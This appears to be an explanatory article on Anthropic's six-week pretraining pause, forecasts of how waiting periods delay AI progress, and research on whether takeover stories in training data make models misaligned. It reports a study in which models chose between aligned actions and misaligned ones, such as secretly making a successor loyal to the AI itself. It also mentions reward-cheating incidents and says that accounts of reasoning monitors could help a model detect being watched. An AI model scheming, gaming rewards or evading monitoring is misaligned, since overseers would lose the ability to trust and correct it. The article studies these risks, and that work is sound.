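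Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. Some readers of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, employees would probably expose a fake pause.

Anthropic's six-week training delay may also do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, used its model to estimate a median postponement of two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start the training with better methods.

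A short wait has more effect if it applies to every new model. Lifland forecasts that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends requiring by law for all leading companies, would postpone it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model as Lifland and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Gould and Bostock point out that this is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

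All these forecasts come from one model of how AI might speed up its own development, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also predict only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal or its model better aligned, the delay could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

The larger disagreement is about how much time people need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, rather than one or two, to learn how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants a pause now, followed by an attempt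 to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China raced ahead, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Slowing AI could also help people who are afraid for their jobs. In Lifland's forecast, the wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That would give workers and governments a little more time to prepare, but it would not determine who received the profits from automation.

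### Takeover stories in training data

Fear of AI could affect AI models as well as people, because the models learn partly from what people write about AI. A language model's training text includes plot summaries of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, news about rogue agents and research papers on machines that deceive their makers. If most of the AI systems in that text lie or resist shutdown, the model may treat this as how an AI assistant behaves. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, after the self-fulfilling prophecy, which Robert Merton illustrated with a bank run.

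In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, along with negative ones about other non-human minds. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed AI systems facing similar temptations and behaving well.

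The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers wrote no documents about the other 1,503, to check whether any effect would spread to them.

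| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Invented documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Invented documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions the examples did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to other questions. A model guessing at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so scores of 45% and 51% show little tendency either way.

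Removing discussion of AI helped, which suggests that ordinary text about AI makes models behave somewhat worse. But the filter removed neutral and favourable writing as well as takeover stories, so the result can't show how much harm the stories alone did.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read good examples. The model that had read extra bad examples throughout its training now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added bad examples only late in training, some of the harm lasted.

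These models were far weaker than today's leading ones and could not work as agents. They chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. The post-training was also simpler than what large companies use, and training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance. The good examples lowered average scores on ordinary tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

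Good examples also failed to prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad behaviour. This limits how much they could have helped with the summer's incidents, which were more likely caused by training that rewarded cheating than by takeover stories. More specific documents may work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which training documents taught a model not to associate exploiting a flawed reward with being a bad AI. Its misbehaviour then no longer spread to other situations.

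There is still a case for worrying about the stories. *Alignment midtraining for animals* relays researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that the problem could become much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written even more negatively about superhuman AI.

But this is a better reason to train models differently than to write less about the danger. People have written stories about rebellious machines for more than a century, and staying silent now will not remove those stories from the web. Developers choose their models' training data, and can add examples of AI behaving well late in training without starting again. In this study, such examples often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, which nobody could write without discussing the danger. Silence would also deprive voters and lawmakers of warnings they may need.

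A few subjects may deserve more care when developers choose training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. Developers could leave those accounts out of the training text while researchers continue to publish them.
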